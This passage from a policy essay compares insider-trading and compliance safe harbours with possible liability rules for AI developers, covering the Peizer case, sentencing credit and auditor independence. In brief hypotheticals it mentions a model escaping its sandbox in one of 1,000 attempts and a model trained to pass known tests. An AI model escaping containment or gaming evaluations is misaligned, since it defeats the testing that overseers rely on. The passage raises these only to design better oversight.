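- They generally can't have overlapping plans, and can use only one single-trade plan in any twelve months.
- Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or end plans.

The waiting period delays an honest seller, but it may deprive a dishonest one of everything he hoped to gain, because his secret will often be public before he can sell. Like the open offer in the health-care counselling harbour, the waiting period makes the misconduct less useful. A certificate is much easier to fake, though a false one may give prosecutors useful evidence.

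### Terren Peizer's two plans

The prosecution of Terren Peizer shows what the waiting period can and can't prevent. Peizer ran Ontrak, a health-care company that depended heavily on one customer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*, he adopted his first plan in May 2021, shortly after learning that the customer had serious doubts about its contract. In August he adopted a second plan minutes after Ontrak's chief negotiator told him the customer would probably leave. Two brokers, a senior colleague and lawyers had warned him to wait before selling, but both times he began the next trading day. Six days after he adopted the second plan, Ontrak announced it had lost the customer, and its shares fell more than 44%.

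A jury convicted him of securities fraud and insider trading in June 2024, and a year later the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The plans didn't protect him, because the jury concluded that he already had inside information when he adopted them. But this was the first criminal insider-trading case based entirely on such plans, more than twenty years after the SEC created them. Few executives leave such clear evidence.

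Peizer argued on appeal that the jury hadn't received key instructions about intent, according to the Daily Journal's *Ontrak CEO cites flawed jury instructions, seeks reversal* (2025). The case ended instead with a full pardon on 16 January 2026, recorded in the Justice Department's *United States v. Terren S. Peizer*. His lawyers, King & Spalding (2026), report that the judge then dismissed the judgment and cancelled the forfeiture of his profits. The SEC dropped its civil case in August.

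In *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, Dunshee (2026) thinks the new waiting period makes a similar case unlikely. That is true of the August plan, which would have had to wait until November to sell any shares. But if Peizer had adopted the May plan early in the month, a 90-day wait might have ended a few days before the announcement on 19 August. A waiting period works well against secrets that soon come out, such as quarterly profits, but less well against a problem that a company can keep quiet for a year.

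### Trading since the repairs

Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, studied 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Before the amendment, 31.1% of planned sales with a known adoption date took place within 90 days of adoption, compared with 1.7% afterwards. Many executives now sell between 90 and 120 days after adopting a plan, so they still wait roughly the minimum time.

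The minimum seems to have been enough to reduce the abuse. Shares used to underperform the market after planned sales. Their relative performance is now 1.9 percentage points better in the month after a sale and 6.3 points better over 180 days. Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan shortly before disappointing profits.

Share prices fell for much of 2022 and mostly rose after the change. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues compared planned sales with sales outside plans. Sales outside plans also looked less opportunistic after the change, but they improved less than planned sales did. The rule therefore probably did improve the timing of planned sales.

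Most of the abuse under plans seems to have stopped after the change, though some may have moved to sales outside them. The researchers looked separately at "potential abusers", executives who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. After the change, these executives used plans less and continued to make suspiciously well-timed sales outside them, but they didn't make many more such sales than before. The label is very broad, covering the people behind 69% of the sales in the sample, many of whom were presumably honest.

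Several hundred sales under new plans broke the waiting rule and so lost the safe harbour. On average, the shares didn't fall significantly after these sales. Some sellers may have just miscounted the days, and under a strict condition that mistake is enough to lose protection.

Executives still tend to cancel selling plans before their company's shares rise, and the company doesn't have to disclose this until its next quarterly or annual report. The SEC was stricter about gifts of shares, which some executives had backdated to get a larger tax deduction, choosing days when the price was high. Executives must now report gifts within two business days, and the suspicious pattern has disappeared. An AI safe harbour should similarly require a developer that cancels a planned safety test to tell a regulator within days, before the model is on sale.

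The repairs also made share prices at the most affected companies slightly less efficient, probably because insiders' trades had been giving information to the market.

### Credit for a compliance programme

Compliance programmes are much harder to assess than share sales. They usually include written policies, training, a hotline for complaints and staff who check that people follow the rules. Since 1991 the US Sentencing Guidelines have allowed a lower fine for a convicted company that had an effective programme. This protects the company less than the British adequate-procedures defence does, because the company still has a conviction.

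A company starts with a culpability score of 5, and an effective compliance programme takes off 3 points. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score, the recommended fine falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime, and it usually doesn't qualify if senior managers took part.

Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced in the thirty years to 2021 got credit for an effective compliance programme, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). The report found that 89.6% had no programme at all. Most were small, with 70.4% employing fewer than 50 people.

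The count includes only companies that courts convicted, so it doesn't support Grilli and colleagues' suggestion that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to prosecutions. It also wouldn't support a critic who argued that programmes don't work because judges rejected nearly all of those they saw. A programme that prevents a crime never comes before a sentencing judge, and prosecutors can settle with a large company that has an impressive programme, or decide not to charge it.

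The table shows three invented countries, each with 10,000 companies. In each country, courts convict 200 companies, 10% of which had a programme, much as in the American figures.

| | Companies with a programme | Offenders among them | Convicted, with a programme | Convicted, without one | Do programmes prevent crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 180 | No, 2% of both groups offend |
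| Country B | 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 180 | Yes, they prevent almost 90% of it |
| Country C | 5,000 | 180 | 20, after prosecutors settle with 160 | 180 | No, 3.6% of both groups offend |

To tell these countries apart, a researcher would have to know how many law-abiding companies have programmes and how many offenders escape conviction. The figure of 11 also understates how often judges give the credit when they can. In fiscal 2025, for example, the U.S. Sentencing Commission recorded that judges applied the guidelines on fines in only 36 of 110 cases.

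### Cosmetic programmes

Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that the law gives companies a reason to adopt compliance programmes that look good and change little. If a programme reduces a company's liability, and a court can't easily distinguish a real one from an imitation, the company will be tempted to adopt the imitation, which is cheaper and doesn't stop employees from making profitable but illegal deals. Krawiec also thought that lawyers and compliance consultants help fill in the details of vague laws and benefit when those details require more compliance work.

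Krawiec reviewed other researchers' studies of ethics codes and similar internal controls and found little sign that they reduced misconduct. Marie McKendall and colleagues, for instance, found in 2002 that companies with stronger ethics programmes didn't have fewer violations of workplace safety law. Such studies can count only the violations that somebody discovers, which is a serious weakness. A good programme may prevent some violations and uncover others, and the two effects can cancel out. The evidence supports Krawiec's doubt that programmes deserve automatic credit, but it doesn't show that most of them are fake.

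Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, was more concerned about the courts. Laws against discrimination at work don't specify exactly what an employer must do, and employers responded to them by creating policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. In Edelman's account, personnel managers and lawyers came to regard these as the normal signs of a fair employer, and eventually judges did too. A judge might then infer from an employer's anti-discrimination policy that it hadn't discriminated, without asking whether anybody followed the policy.

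*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested this on 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It recorded whether the judge mentioned such a structure, treated it as relevant, or deferred to it without examining whether it was adequate. All three became more common over time. Judges were more likely to defer when the worker suing had little power and when the case depended on something judges couldn't observe directly.

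The study doesn't show how many of these employers had discriminated, so some of the deference may have led to the right result. It also concerns civil cases. But it is worrying if the pattern carries over to AI. A court can't directly observe whether an executive consciously disregarded a risk, so it may treat a thick safety file as the next best evidence. Juries don't always defer. A British jury convicted Skansen even though one of the company's policies hung on its office wall.

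### Do any programmes work?

American prosecutors know that some compliance programmes are cosmetic. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it first published in 2017 and has revised several times, tells them to ask whether a programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. To check that a company has more than a written policy, a prosecutor might ask how many hotline complaints it investigated, or whether a manager who broke the rules still got a bonus.

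Prosecutors also keep watching some companies after a settlement. ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review* reports that the Justice Department's fraud section oversees the compliance programmes of 39 companies. Only six have an independent monitor, while the other 33 report on themselves. The department narrowed its policy on using monitors in May 2025, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review*, so it will probably depend even more on what companies tell it.

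Some research finds that programmes can have an effect. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces over about three decades. Employers that put a person or committee in charge of increasing diversity among managers made the broadest gains, while diversity training did much less. This is encouraging for rules that make a named executive responsible for AI safety, although diversifying management is very different from containing an AI model.

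*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, is more directly relevant to reckless companies. It examines American industrial plants that had publicly committed to policing their own compliance with air-pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor record. So a voluntary programme may have the least effect at the companies that most need one, and inspections seem to help make it work.

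### Precise conditions and vague ones

A legislature can write a precise condition, such as "keep these ten documents", or a vague one, such as "run a programme that works in practice". If the condition is precise, careful people know when they have done enough, but so do box-tickers. A vague condition is harder to game, but careful people must again guess what a jury will think.

Giorgos Tsetis, who invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, wants leaders to stay worried. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argues from his experience of running a supplements company that personal exposure to liability makes a leader "worry about what isn't on the list". This is the best argument for a vague standard. But the same worry can stop a leader from releasing a good model. Tsetis's company also succeeded despite the risk of liability, so it is poor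 evidence of how many others gave up.

A list of ten documents could work like the harbour in the earlier worked example, which cut the careful leader's chance of conviction to 0.5% and the reckless leader's to 5%. Both then released their models, so the harbour failed to deter the reckless leader. A vague requirement might leave the chances at 2.5% and 20%, still too high for either to release, so it would deter the careful leader as well.

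The insider-trading rule suggests that a precise condition can reduce abuse if a dishonest person can't meet it and still get what he wanted. Executives follow the rule's 90-day wait almost to the day, yet abuse under the plans has fallen. The reckless leader in the example skips the safety work to release his product sooner. If the safe harbour required every developer to wait 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it, skipping the tests would no longer save him any time. He would either wait and lose most of his gain, or release early without protection and face the original 30% chance of conviction.

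The careful leader would spend much of the 60 days testing anyway. But her benefit from releasing was only 2, so if any extra delay reduced that benefit by more than 1.5, she would no longer release, even with the harbour. The wait also wouldn't deter someone who skips tests because he fears the results. The law would have to require the tests themselves to deter him.

The SEC noted that, before it required waiting periods, many companies had already imposed them on their own executives instead of investigating what each one knew. It took this as a sign that a general rule was a reasonable compromise between accuracy and cost. Precise rules are harder to write for AI because nobody has a long record of releases from which to work out how many days are enough. A regulator would probably get the first number wrong and have to change it.

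### Judging a developer by results

A law could protect a developer whose model performs well enough in tests, whatever paperwork she keeps. This rule would be much harder to satisfy with documents than the NIST framework, but unless it fixed the number of tests, it would favour the developer who ran the fewest. If a model escapes from its sandbox once in every 1,000 attempts, a developer who runs 100 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no escape. She would need roughly 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

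The tests must also resemble real use. A developer who knows the exact test in advance can train the model to pass it, much as a chief executive can time the company's news to suit a trading plan. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

Data on outcomes are more useful for repairing a safe harbour than for convicting individuals. The averages in the trading studies couldn't prove any one executive guilty, but the SEC could see from them which conditions people were abusing. The SEC didn't repair the safe harbour until thirteen years after Jagolinzer published his article, partly because the best data were on paper forms that it threw away. An AI law that created a safe harbour could require developers to report every serious incident, along with which of the safe harbour's conditions they had met. Researchers could then check whether protected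 developers had fewer incidents than others, although with so few frontier developers they would need to count near misses as well as disasters.

### Paying the auditor differently

Outside auditors can check whether a company actually runs its programme but, like Ball's private certifiers, they may be lenient with a company that pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor to measure its pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

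For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

An AI regulator could copy the method for things that a second auditor can measure again, such as whether a test computer can reach the internet. It would work less well for a judgment that a model is safe overall, because honest experts may disagree and nobody can repeat the measurement. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. If only three firms can audit a frontier model, they will expect to work for the same few developers again and may not want to offend them.

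### Losing protection by knowing too much

A safe harbour can also exclude anyone who actually knew of the danger. Rule 10b5-1 has always had such an exclusion, which is why Peizer's plans didn't protect him. But the exclusion helped only in a case with unusually good evidence, so it can't replace conditions that an outsider can check. Still, it may not have to succeed often. In the worked example, raising the reckless leader's chance of conviction from 5% to 8% would deter him.

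Thorough testing always reveals some danger, so an exclusion for developers who knew of any danger would discourage it. The exclusion should apply only if a developer knew that a safeguard she was relying on had failed, or that a report she had submitted was seriously wrong, and went ahead anyway. An executive who read an engineer's message that "the sandbox has an open connection" and let the test continue would then lose her protection. She would keep it if she had read only that "the model might be able to hack", since the sandbox was there to contain that risk.

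An executive might respond by making sure such messages never reach her. The law could require the company to send any written warning about a safeguard to a named executive within, say, two days, and make it a separate offence to deliberately withhold one. Prosecutors would still have to prove that she received and understood the warning, but they would have a dated message as evidence.
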